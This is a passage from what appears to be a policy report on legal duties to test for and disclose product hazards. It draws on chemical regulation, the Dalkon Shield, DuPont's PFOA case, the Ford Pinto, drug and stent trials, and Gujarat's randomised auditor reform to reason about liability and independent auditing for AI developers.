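Chemical makers have faced the same choice as the participants in those experiments, whether to look for possible harm, but with millions of dollars at stake. Lawsuits and regulators have since opened many of their files. American law has also applied both kinds of rule to the industry. Companies must test new drugs and pesticides before selling them, but for most industrial chemicals they have had to report the dangers they learned of without having to look for them.

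### Immunity for ignorance

In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, estimated how much toxicity information existed for different categories of chemicals. Wagner (1997) reproduced its figures in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*.

| Category | Must the maker test before sale? | No toxicity information | Enough for a complete health assessment |
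|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | Yes, if new | 25% | 18% |
| Pesticides and their inactive ingredients | Yes | 38% | 10% |
| Food additives | Yes, if new | 46% | 5% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | No | 56% | 2% |
| Industrial chemicals, over 1m pounds a year | Rarely | 78% | 0% |

People knew more about the chemicals that companies had to test, but the duty does not explain the whole difference. Drugs and pesticides are meant to act on living things, so their makers would have tested many of them anyway. The duty was also badly enforced. The Council found that most of the gaps in data on regulated products existed because companies had skipped required tests. Among industrial chemicals, companies tested high-volume substances no more often than low-volume ones, and worrying substances no more often than apparently harmless ones. Firms voluntarily looking for danger would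 have tested the worrying ones first.

Wagner blames the law of causation for part of this. A person who sues over a disease must show that the product can cause it. If the disease is a cancer that appears decades after exposure, only scientific research can show that, and the manufacturer is in the best position to do the research. A manufacturer that does no research will usually win the suit. One that does the research and finds a danger gives victims the proof they need and a reason to ask for punitive damages. Some states protect a company whose testing was state of the art, but plaintiffs can often sue in a state that doesn't, and a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short.

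This weakens the finding in Shavell's economic model that strict liability leads firms to gather the right amount of information. Wagner objects that the model assumes victims can learn from someone else what caused their injuries. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove fault, but they must still prove what caused their injuries. The developer in the earlier example can spend $50m on average to test for a hazard and fix it. If victims of an untested model could prove what hurt them only 5% of the time, the developer would expect to pay $10m in damages if it skipped the test, even under strict liability.

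Wagner limits her argument to delayed harms and accepts that victims can more easily prove an immediate injury. By that reasoning, a developer whose model helps someone break into a hospital's computers is less protected by its ignorance than one whose chatbot slowly worsens users' mental health.

Margaret Berger, a scholar of evidence law, proposed a more radical remedy the same year in *Eliminating General Causation*. Victims would no longer have to prove that a substance can cause their kind of illness, and companies would be liable for failing to develop and disclose important information about its risks. Wagner would instead make a manufacturer that had skipped basic tests disprove causation. Under either change, companies would no longer benefit from not knowing the risks, but they would also pay people whom their products had not hurt. If a million people used a harmless, untested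 chemical and 1% of them would have developed a certain cancer anyway, the manufacturer could face 10,000 claims for harm it did not cause.

#### How strong the evidence is

Wagner also looked at 43 poorly understood chemicals on a federal disclosure list. Each typically appeared in 10 to 1,000 times as many patents as published toxicity studies. Patent activity was almost unrelated to long-term animal testing, with a correlation of 0.09. But the number of published court opinions was strongly correlated with the number of studies of human populations, at 0.94.

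The second figure fits the theory that research leads to lawsuits, but lawsuits also prompt research, and a chemical that hurts many people will lead to both. Court opinions did not correlate with long-term animal studies, which puzzled Wagner. The 43 chemicals were not a random sample, and she acknowledges that such data cannot prove that liability rules cause companies to avoid testing.

Companies have reason to fear research, even on fairly safe products. After a 1979 study suggested that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin was linked to birth defects, lawsuits against its maker rose sharply. The company withdrew the drug in 1983, and scientists came to believe that it was at most a weak cause of birth defects.

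Some ignorance of hazards is accidental. Wagner cites a study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who found that design work was so divided among departments that managers could wrongly assume someone else had tested for safety. Assigning the duty to test to a specific person would help prevent this, even if nobody was avoiding the facts.

### The Dalkon Shield

The A.H. Robins Company sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the uterus, in the early 1970s. The device did not need federal approval at the time. Wagner's notes, drawn from court records and two books on the case, show that the company first failed to investigate and then hid what it found.

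Robins's director of scientific development wrote that the company lacked adequate animal data on the device's long-term safety. According to another memo, nobody had formally tested the stability of the string attached to it, and some employees feared the string could carry bacteria into the uterus. Nearly three years after sales began, the project's coordinator wrote that it was "about time" to collect data on how the uterine environment affected the device.

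Robins started a two-year study on baboons eight months after it began selling the device. One of eight animals died, and three of ten suffered a perforated uterus. The company never gave the results to the medical profession. Later a staff scientist examined 303 used strings and found defects in all but 35. His boss swore that the company had kept no written record of the examinations.

According to a lawyer for the victims, the defence kept company officials from seeing the information its lawyers had gathered, so that the officials could testify that they had no evidence the Shield was more harmful than similar devices. In 1987 the Kansas Supreme Court upheld punitive damages, citing evidence that Robins had dropped or concealed unfavourable studies and burned hundreds of documents.

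Plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that recalling the device in 1974 would have cost about $50m. Robins instead spent nearly $500m on settlements and legal bills, and filed for bankruptcy in 1985. Another manufacturer could conclude that it should test early and recall quickly, or that it should avoid investigating its product's hazards. Wagner fears that companies draw the second conclusion, especially about products already on sale.

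Cases like this one come to light because people sue. A company that tests a product, finds a danger and quietly cancels the launch leaves no court record, so the famous cases cannot show how common concealment is.

### Reporting what the company already knows

Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a US law of 1976, any company that "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The duty covers only information the company has, so a company that has done no testing usually has nothing to report.

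Even companies that had information about hazards often did not report it. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) describes companies that found serious effects, such as tumours in animals, and then explained them away by weighing them against other evidence. EPA maintained that companies should report such findings without that further evaluation. Companies replied that the penalties were high enough to discourage anyone from searching old files. Arlen predicted this effect for corporate crime, where tougher penalties can lead a company to police itself less.

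EPA responded by offering reduced penalties. A company that audited its files and submitted unreported studies would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1m. A company that submitted 167 animal studies would reach the cap and pay nothing for any more. Each study counted as an admitted violation, and EPA promised to pursue companies that did not take part. EPA (1991) revised the terms that April to encourage companies to send studies as they found them, instead of all at the end.

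Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies. The discount was large in a case against Hewlett-Packard, where EPA capped the company's total liability for a later audit at $600,000. The audit produced nine substantial-risk reports, and according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, each would have been a million-dollar case without the cap.

The backlog of ten thousand unreported studies complicates Wagner's argument, because she thought secret testing by manufacturers was unlikely to be widespread. The studies suggest that companies knew more than the published research showed. But nearly 50,000 unregulated chemicals were in commerce, and each could need several studies, so most of the ignorance about their hazards was probably real.

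#### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, a synthetic chemical, to make Teflon. In December 2005 it agreed to pay a fine of $10.25m, then the largest EPA had obtained through its own administrative process, and to spend $6.25m on environmental projects, according to EPA (2005). Seven of the eight counts were for violations of section 8(e), according to WaterWorld's *DuPont to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA case over Teflon chemical*. DuPont did not admit guilt or liability. By then PFOA was in the blood of 95% of Americans tested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

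EPA said that DuPont had risk information as early as 1981 (*DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*). The fine came to about $430,000 for each year that DuPont failed to report after that, when its annual sales were above $25bn. EPA acted after a petition from an advocacy organisation, the Environmental Working Group, rather than finding the violation itself, according to the group's own release, CSRwire's *EPA Fines Teflon Maker DuPont for Chemical Cover-Up* (2005). A company that expected to keep its files private had little financial reason to report.

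EPA later relied partly on information it gathered through the settlement when it issued drinking-water orders for the area around DuPont's West Virginia plant.

People who lived near that plant obtained far more money by suing. In a separate settlement, DuPont agreed to pay for a panel of epidemiologists to study PFOA's effects, and not to dispute that PFOA could cause any disease the panel linked to it. Using data on about 69,000 residents, the panel reported by 2012 that PFOA had a probable link to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, paid about $671m to settle some 3,500 claims.

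The panel supplied the proof of causation that Wagner had complained was missing. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, favours making such research a regular part of liability, building on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which courts would make defendants pay for missing research. But someone must still have enough evidence to bring the first lawsuit. DuPont's own documents helped the residents do so, and a company that had never measured PFOA would have had no such documents.

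#### Reports that nobody could read

A report to a regulator protects people only if someone acts on it. EPA stopped publishing section 8(e) reports in January 2019, leaving the public without information about 1,240 chemicals, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021). Even EPA staff had trouble accessing the reports. The agency resumed publication in 2022.

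Companies could also make their filings less useful by claiming the chemical's name as a trade secret, since a doctor or rival manufacturer can do little with a warning about an unnamed substance. *Decades of Out of Control CBI* reports that about 70% of the notices companies filed for new chemicals from 1979 to 1982 included such a claim, and argues that companies made more secrecy claims as they learned that unjustified ones had little or no consequence. In 2011, EPA reported that it had opened more than 1,000 previously restricted health and safety studies.

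### Consumer products

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act applies a similar duty to toys, appliances and other household goods. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

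This duty goes further than section 8(e), because the Commission treats a firm as knowing what it would have learned by following up complaints with reasonable care. Ignoring complaints is therefore no defense. A firm normally has ten working days to investigate and must report within 24 hours of finding something reportable. But the section does not require a firm to test a product that has drawn no complaints. Under the same rule, OpenAI would have had to follow up its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update, but not to build a sycophancy evaluation that nobody had thought necessary.

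Individuals can be punished as well as companies. In 2016 the appliance maker Gree agreed to pay $15.45m over dehumidifiers that overheated and caught fire, partly for failing to report the hazard. In 2023 a jury convicted two executives of related American companies of failing to report, in the first criminal prosecution of individuals under the section. An executive who may go to prison has a stronger reason to report than a company that treats a fine as a business expense, but also a stronger reason to avoid learning about hazards.

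Congress requires testing as well as reporting for children's products. In 2008, after a series of recalls of toys with lead paint, it required manufacturers to have accredited laboratories test these products against federal safety standards. Testing works well for lead because laboratories know exactly what to measure.

### Europe's duty to test

The EU took the opposite approach to industrial chemicals in its REACH regulation, in force since June 2007. The principle is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety information. Higher tonnages require more information. The company may use existing studies or, with justification, data on a similar chemical.

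By the last main registration deadline, in May 2018, companies had filed about 88,000 registrations covering roughly 21,500 substances. The European Commission's 2018 review put the cost of the first two deadlines, in 2010 and 2013, at about €2.5bn. Those deadlines brought in some 7,000 substances, an average of about €350,000 each. Officials had originally expected about 30,000 substances. Some of the missing substances may have been dangerous products that companies preferred to drop, and others harmless products that sold too little to cover the cost.

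When the agency checked registration files, it found important information missing in about two-thirds of them. It had chosen many of these files for checking because they looked weak, so the rate for all files is probably lower. German federal agencies reviewed the highest-volume substances more systematically and in 2018 judged about a third of the files deficient. The agency had to check only 5% of files in each tonnage band until 2020, when the Commission raised the requirement to 20%.

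These deficient files resemble the empty test in the economic example. A company could sell a chemical once the agency accepted its registration as complete, even if the file was poor. But the duty made the gaps visible, so a regulator can demand a missing study from a named company. Under section 8(e), by contrast, it cannot distinguish a company that found nothing from one that never looked.

Regulators have acted on some of what they learned. By 2025 the EU had listed about 250 "substances of very high concern", equal to just over 1% of the substances registered by 2018. Companies need special permission to use 59 substances. The regulation's list of restrictions has more than 70 entries, many from earlier laws. Newer entries cover chemicals in tattoo inks and intentionally added microplastics.

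#### The United States by comparison

Under the original 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA could order companies to test a chemical only if it already had enough information to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that many people might be exposed to it. Makers of new chemicals had to submit whatever safety data they had, but according to Wagner, only about 17% of their notices contained any information on long-term effects. By 1989, EPA had received complete test data on only six of the chemicals it had ordered companies to test.

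Companies also fought the orders. In a case decided by Judge Garwood, the chemical industry's trade association and five cumene producers and processors asked a federal appeals court to cancel a rule requiring tests on cumene, an industrial chemical. Hayes and Rawson explained in *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* that EPA had to show that an existing chemical presented or would present an unreasonable risk before restricting it. In 1991 the same appeals court struck down most of EPA's ban on asbestos. In 2016 Congress made it easier for EPA to order testing.

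Publicity sometimes led to testing that the law had not. In 1997 the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy organisation, showed that most high-volume chemicals lacked basic public data on health effects. EPA and the industry's trade association confirmed the finding and joined a programme to test 2,800 chemicals in five years instead of the 40 previously expected, according to the Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals*. Companies volunteered early for more than 1,100 of them, perhaps encouraged by the threat of regulation.

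The transatlantic comparison supports only the conclusion that a general duty to test produced far more files than a rule that made the regulator justify each request. It does not show how much safer Europeans became, because nobody has measured chemical exposure and illness under REACH against what would have happened without it. The same regulation also changed the EU's powers to restrict chemicals, so some of the restrictions might have followed without the new data. Many large producers sell in both markets, so Americans benefit from studies done for Europe.

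### The Ford Pinto

In 1972 a car struck a stalled Ford Pinto from behind on a California freeway. The Pinto burst into flames, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and badly burning her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw $125m in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5m.

According to the popular account, Ford calculated that paying for burned customers would be cheaper than fixing the car. This account is based on a Ford memo that compared the $137m cost of an $11 improvement to each of 12.5 million vehicles with a benefit of $49.5m. The benefit included 180 avoided deaths, valued at $200,000 each, as well as avoided burn injuries and vehicle losses.

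Gary Schwartz corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had written the memo for federal regulators considering a rule on fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were the whole industry's annual sales of cars and light trucks, and the $200,000 came from the regulators' own estimate of the cost of a death. The judge kept the memo out of Grimshaw's trial, so it could not have caused the jury's anger. Journalists had reported 500 or more deaths, but federal investigators found 27 in rear-end Pinto fires. Schwartz concluded that the Pinto was about as safe overall as other small cars, though worse in that kind of accident.

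His correction does not clear Ford, which had crash-tested the design and seen fuel tanks fail at about 21 miles an hour. Evidence at the trial indicated that improvements costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Fitting them to the 1.5 million cars that Ford recalled in 1978 would have cost about $23m, or $850,000 per death if they had prevented all 27 deaths. That is more than the $200,000 at which regulators valued a life, but far less than the $3m or $6m used in Viscusi's jury experiments.

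A duty to investigate would have changed little at Ford, which had run the tests and understood the results. A rule setting the results the car had to achieve could have changed its design, and federal regulators did apply a standard for fuel leaks in rear-end collisions from the 1977 model year. DuPont, which also knew about its hazard, needed a stronger reason to disclose it, such as a higher chance that someone would find out. Only a company that has avoided learning about a hazard needs a duty to test. Laws like California's, which let developers decide what test results would stop a release, are therefore weakest against a developer that tests its model thoroughly, finds a hazard and sells the model anyway.

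## Drug approval, pollution planning and safety audits: measured effects

Company files show why particular firms looked for hazards or avoided them, but not what those firms would have done under another rule. Estimating that requires a comparison, such as the years before a law took effect, a country without the law, or factories chosen by lottery. Economists have made such comparisons for medicines, heart devices and factory pollution. Most of their studies compare more investigation with less, and none of those described here directly compares a duty to investigate with a knowing-hazard rule. They are therefore better evidence about what compulsory investigation can achieve than about how the two rules compare.

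### Drug approval after 1962

Before 1962, American companies had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. Congress changed the law after European mothers who had taken the drug thalidomide gave birth to babies with deformities. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market, but some American doctors had received it for experiments. The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments also required companies to prove that a drug worked as claimed. They removed the time limit and let the FDA change or stop clinical tests.

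Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much the stricter duty reduced the number of new drugs. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year containing a single chemical not previously marketed. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1. To check whether something other than the law explained the fall, Peltzman modelled introductions from 1948 to 1962 using the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model's forecast for the following years was about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

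That forecast rests on only 15 annual observations. Drug introductions had fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model attributes this drop to market conditions and predicts a recovery. If chemists were instead running out of easy discoveries, some of the later shortfall would have happened without the law.

In Peltzman's model, the American shortfall in new drugs was 66% in 1966–71. Britain provides a check on this estimate because its drug makers drew on the same science. The number of new drugs introduced in the United States fell from 1.13 times the British number in 1960–61 to 0.52 times in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the loss, because most new British drugs came from firms that also sold in the United States and might abandon a drug if American testing made it unprofitable.

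The effect on patients depends on which drugs the law kept off the market. Introductions of new brand names and combinations of old ingredients fell by 68%, compared with 61% for new chemicals. The difference should have been far larger if the law had mainly kept out useless products. Peltzman estimated that patients lost much more by going without effective drugs than they saved on ineffective ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. He reached the same conclusion when he used experts' evaluations of drugs instead of market evidence.

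Economists have debated the estimate since McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it. Its main limitation for AI is that Peltzman left drug safety out of this calculation, whereas the chief purpose of a duty to look for catastrophic risks is safety. The fall in drug introductions is more relevant because it shows that a demanding duty can stop many products from appearing. A drop in the number of AI models released would therefore not by itself prove that the duty had stopped the dangerous ones.

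### What extra testing of heart stents was worth

After the Dalkon Shield injured thousands of women, Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976. Makers of high-risk devices now generally have to run large randomised trials to show that a device is safe and effective. The EU's 1993 rules required less. Manufacturers could choose among private certifiers called notified bodies, which usually accepted smaller, cheaper trials.

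*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) used this difference to study coronary stents, small mesh tubes that doctors insert into narrowed arteries. From 2004 to 2013, European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, and American doctors had 11. These counts overstate the difference for an individual patient, because a typical European hospital used eight different stents and a typical American one used five. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

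Americans had better information than Europeans about the stents available to them. Manufacturers had published a trial before launch for 86% of the stents sold in the United States, compared with 20% in Europe. Among stents with published trials, the median number of patients tested was 1,313 for those sold in the United States and 280 for those sold in Europe.

#### Did doctors use the information?

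European hospitals were already using some stents that were still going through American trials. As the trials went on, European doctors' use of these stents became steadier and rose on average. Use of stents that were not in American trials showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town concluded that doctors were learning from the trial results.

Manufacturers chose which stents to enter in American trials, and they chose better ones. That would undermine the comparison if doctors had also been less sure about those stents initially, because they would have had more to learn. Grennan and Town found that doctors were similarly uncertain about trial and non-trial stents when the stents entered the European market.

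#### Delay against information

Extra trials give doctors better information but keep patients waiting. In Grennan and Town's model, the uncertainty that remains after *T* extra months of trials is

*σ*²(*T*) = 1 / (1/*σ*<sub>Q</sub>² + 1/*σ*<sub>EU</sub>² + *T*/*σ*<sub>A</sub>²)

Here *σ*<sub>Q</sub> is how much new stents vary in quality, *σ*<sub>EU</sub> is the error in the European tests, and *σ*<sub>A</sub> is the error in one month of American-style trials. Each extra month of trials adds the same amount to the denominator, so uncertainty falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Each month also costs the manufacturer about $1.6m.

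| Testing before sale | Remaining uncertainty (*σ*) | Eligible patients given a stent | Average amount by which the chosen stent disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| EU requirement | 0.19 | 24.0% | $560 |
| EU plus 6 months | 0.16 | 26.4% | $429 |
| EU plus 12 months | 0.14 | 27.9% | $348 |
| EU plus 18 months | 0.13 | 29.0% | $292 |
| EU plus 30 months | 0.11 | 30.3% | $221 |

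The first row is the least reliable because no stent in the data reached the market without testing. But the table shows that a testing duty can help sellers as well as buyers, because doctors use a product more when they trust the evidence for it.

Grennan and Town estimated that trials 16 or 17 months longer than the EU required would maximize the total benefit to patients and manufacturers, after testing costs. Trials of that length would raise the benefit by 3.9% to 6.3% over the EU's rules, depending on how many manufacturers gave up because of the cost. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. Manufacturers would not reliably have chosen trials this long themselves, because the cost of a longer trial often exceeded the extra profit.

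Europeans also benefited from US trials that the EU did not require. If the United States had asked for no more testing than the EU, the total benefit in Europe would have been 6.4% lower. When Grennan and Town accounted for the information from these trials, their estimate of the EU's gain from stricter rules of its own fell by more than half. AI legislators face a similar temptation to leave testing to others, because a serious fault found under one government's rules would usually be fixed for users everywhere. The EU has since tightened its clinical requirements for devices, a change the two economists, writing for LSE, called a step in the right direction.

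#### When more testing is not worth it

The best length of trial depends on how much the trial reveals. If each month had been a fifth as informative, the best extension in the model would have been at most one month, with almost no benefit. If each month had been half as informative, the best extension would have been six to 13 months, and the total benefit would have risen by at most 2.4%. If each month had been five times as informative, the best extension would have been only nine to 11 months, but the benefit would have risen by 12.6% to 14.5%. Better tests therefore justify a shorter delay and make the duty more valuable. A law that fixed a long waiting period for weak AI tests would impose a longer delay for less benefit.

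Information gathered after launch can also replace some testing before it. European hospitals learned almost nothing about stents from ordinary use because nobody systematically linked stents to patient outcomes. If ordinary use had provided information as good as a trial's at no cost, extra trials before sale would have been unnecessary and the total benefit 15–18% higher.

An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers is closer to this ideal than a hospital was. OpenAI, for example, noticed the fault in its GPT-4o update within two days. But monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when the first failure could be catastrophic, or when the developer has published the model's weights and cannot withdraw them.

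#### What the stent study leaves out

The United States and Europe both required basic safety testing, so Grennan and Town could not estimate what happens without it. The direct evidence on safety is disputed. Grennan and Town describe Boston Consulting Group reports that found no difference in recalls between the two systems. The FDA responded with 12 devices that Europe had approved and the FDA had not. Four had caused serious harm to patients, and the other eight would have failed the FDA's effectiveness standard. The agency chose these cases to make its point, so they do not show how often Europe approved harmful or ineffective devices.

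The model also treats the set of stents already invented as fixed. If strict rules discourage companies from starting research, they cost more than Grennan and Town estimate. Peltzman's count of new drugs captures more of that cost, which may be one reason he reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The two studies also cover different products, four decades apart.

### Plans without required reductions

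A company cannot sell a drug that fails its trials, but some other duties to investigate let the firm decide what to do with the results. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes rules of this kind, which require a firm to manage a risk without specifying a technology or a level of safety. One example is Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that requires managers to assess possible accidents, write an emergency plan, train employees and tell the surrounding community about the risks. California's SB 53 works in much the same way for AI developers.

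In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals that required plants to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those under such laws with those that weren't. Plants with planning duties cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process to create less waste.

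The pollution planning results are the best evidence that compulsory investigation can improve conduct even if the law doesn't say what must follow. One plausible reason is that wasted chemicals cost money, so a plant made to look for waste may find savings it had overlooked. An AI developer has less to gain from finding that its model could help someone attack a hospital, because the hospital would suffer most of the damage. Planning duties probably change conduct less when fixing the problem saves the firm nothing. Their effect may also fade once plants have made the cheapest improvements, unless each new plan has to go further than the last.

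The comparison has two main weaknesses. States did not adopt planning laws at random, and a state that passed one may have tightened its inspections at about the same time. Following the same plants for years controls for permanent differences between them, but not for changes that coincided with the law.

The other weakness is that plants report their own releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register from which the data came. A plant can lower its reported pollution by changing how it measures or estimates its releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar programmes, notes that closer monitoring could push reported releases either up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Suppose a plant releases 100 tonnes of a chemical but reports 60. If better checks lead it to cut its releases to 80 tonnes and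 report them honestly, its reported releases will rise by a third, although its actual releases have fallen by a fifth.

### Firms that audit themselves

Regulators can also reward firms for looking for their own violations. After its 1991 offer of capped fines to chemical makers, EPA adopted a general policy of reducing penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their violations. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms that reported their own violations and committed to self-policing later complied better and polluted less. Regulators also shifted enforcement effort away from these firms, and the firms' later improvement suggests that this was reasonable.

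A firm that volunteers for such a programme may already have decided to improve, perhaps after hiring a better manager, and might have done so without any reduction in penalties. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011), in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?*, tried to control for the factors that lead a plant to audit itself. They found no significant long-run effect of audits on compliance with hazardous-waste rules among manufacturing plants in Michigan. Plants with poor compliance records were also less likely to conduct audits. A null result from one state does not prove that audits are useless, but it is a reason to doubt that auditing alone explains the improvement elsewhere.

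In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 to study which American plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants were less likely to do so if they had poor records or had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions.

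These results suggest what to expect from the Texas AI law, which gives a developer a defence if it discovers its own violation. Careful developers will probably use the defence more than careless ones, even though testing by careless developers matters more. Texas also has no routine inspections of AI developers that would keep the careless ones under pressure.

### The Gujarat experiment

The pollution studies have two recurring problems: firms or states choose whether to take part, and firms supply the data. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that avoided both in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The researchers used a lottery to decide which factories would have their auditors chosen and paid differently, then sent independent teams to measure the pollution.

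#### How the ordinary audits worked

Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. An outside auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and recommended improvements. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

To keep auditors independent, the rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, limited an auditor to three consecutive years at the same plant, and allowed a dishonest auditor to be stripped of its certificate. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. Regulators assumed the reports were unreliable and barely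 reviewed them, and industry groups asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow up on them.

#### What the researchers changed

The sample consisted of all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for two years and left 240 under the old one.

Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Independent engineers repeated a randomly selected 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew these visits might happen, but not when.

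In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The average was still 45,000, the same as the flat fee.

#### What happened to the reports

The lottery made the two groups of plants comparable. Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, and these showed how much the ordinary audits had concealed. The table gives results for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in boiler smoke.

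| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Lottery |
| Who paid | The plant | Central fund |
| Auditors' readings just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for this pollutant, while the engineers found that 59% did. Many auditors had apparently invented plausible figures just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

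The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants covered by the reform, so the change came mainly from the incentives and not from more honest auditors joining the scheme. The reform didn't eliminate false reporting, since auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the engineers did.

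#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, independent teams measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was lower at the reformed plants by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

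Yet the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because many plants were so far over the limit that a large improvement still left them in breach. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, the limit was 30mg per litre, and plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191mg. A reduction of 0.30 standard deviations would lower that average by about 61mg, to about 130mg, which is still far above the limit.

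The dirtiest plants made almost all of the improvement. Gujarat's regulator used its harshest measures, threatening closure or cutting off utilities, in under 10% of cases when a reading was over the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. About a tenth of the plants had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the experiment. Once auditors began to report honestly, the worst polluters had good reason to expect punishment, while plants slightly over the limit had much less to fear and changed little.

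#### How far to trust the result

The lottery makes this the strongest causal evidence on auditing described here, but the estimated effect on pollution is less certain than the estimated effect on reporting. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduced the estimated fall in pollution from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

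The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered most. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, though everyone in the reformed group received it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money without reporting more accurately. If plants still hire their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to be known for leniency even when their measurements are repeated.

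About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year. Some had closed or were ineligible, but others seem to have preferred risking a penalty to having their pollution reported. Under a duty to investigate, the penalty for not investigating needs to be at least as serious as the likely penalty for a bad result. Otherwise the firms with the most to hide will be the ones that don't comply.

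Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. Those figures depend on strong assumptions about how much damage pollution does, and they include only part of what plants spent on reducing it. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

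### Would the same reforms work for AI audits?

The FRONTIER Act would have large developers hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did before the reform. Companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to do the same. In every auditing market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm hired the auditor, so Congress would be copying normal practice and its main weakness, the auditor's conflict of interest.

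FRONTIER's threat to withdraw a verifier's licence resembles a power that Gujarat's regulator already had, which did little while nobody repeated the auditors' measurements. A federal regulator could instead assign auditors to developers, charge each developer a set fee, and have a second team rerun a sample of the tests. Rotating auditors would probably not be enough, because Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could serve the same plant.

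Some details would need to change. Assignments should probably last several years, because auditors need time to learn how a frontier developer works. There are only a few frontier developers, so an audit firm could get most of its income from a handful of customers. That makes it more important that developers do not choose their own auditors.

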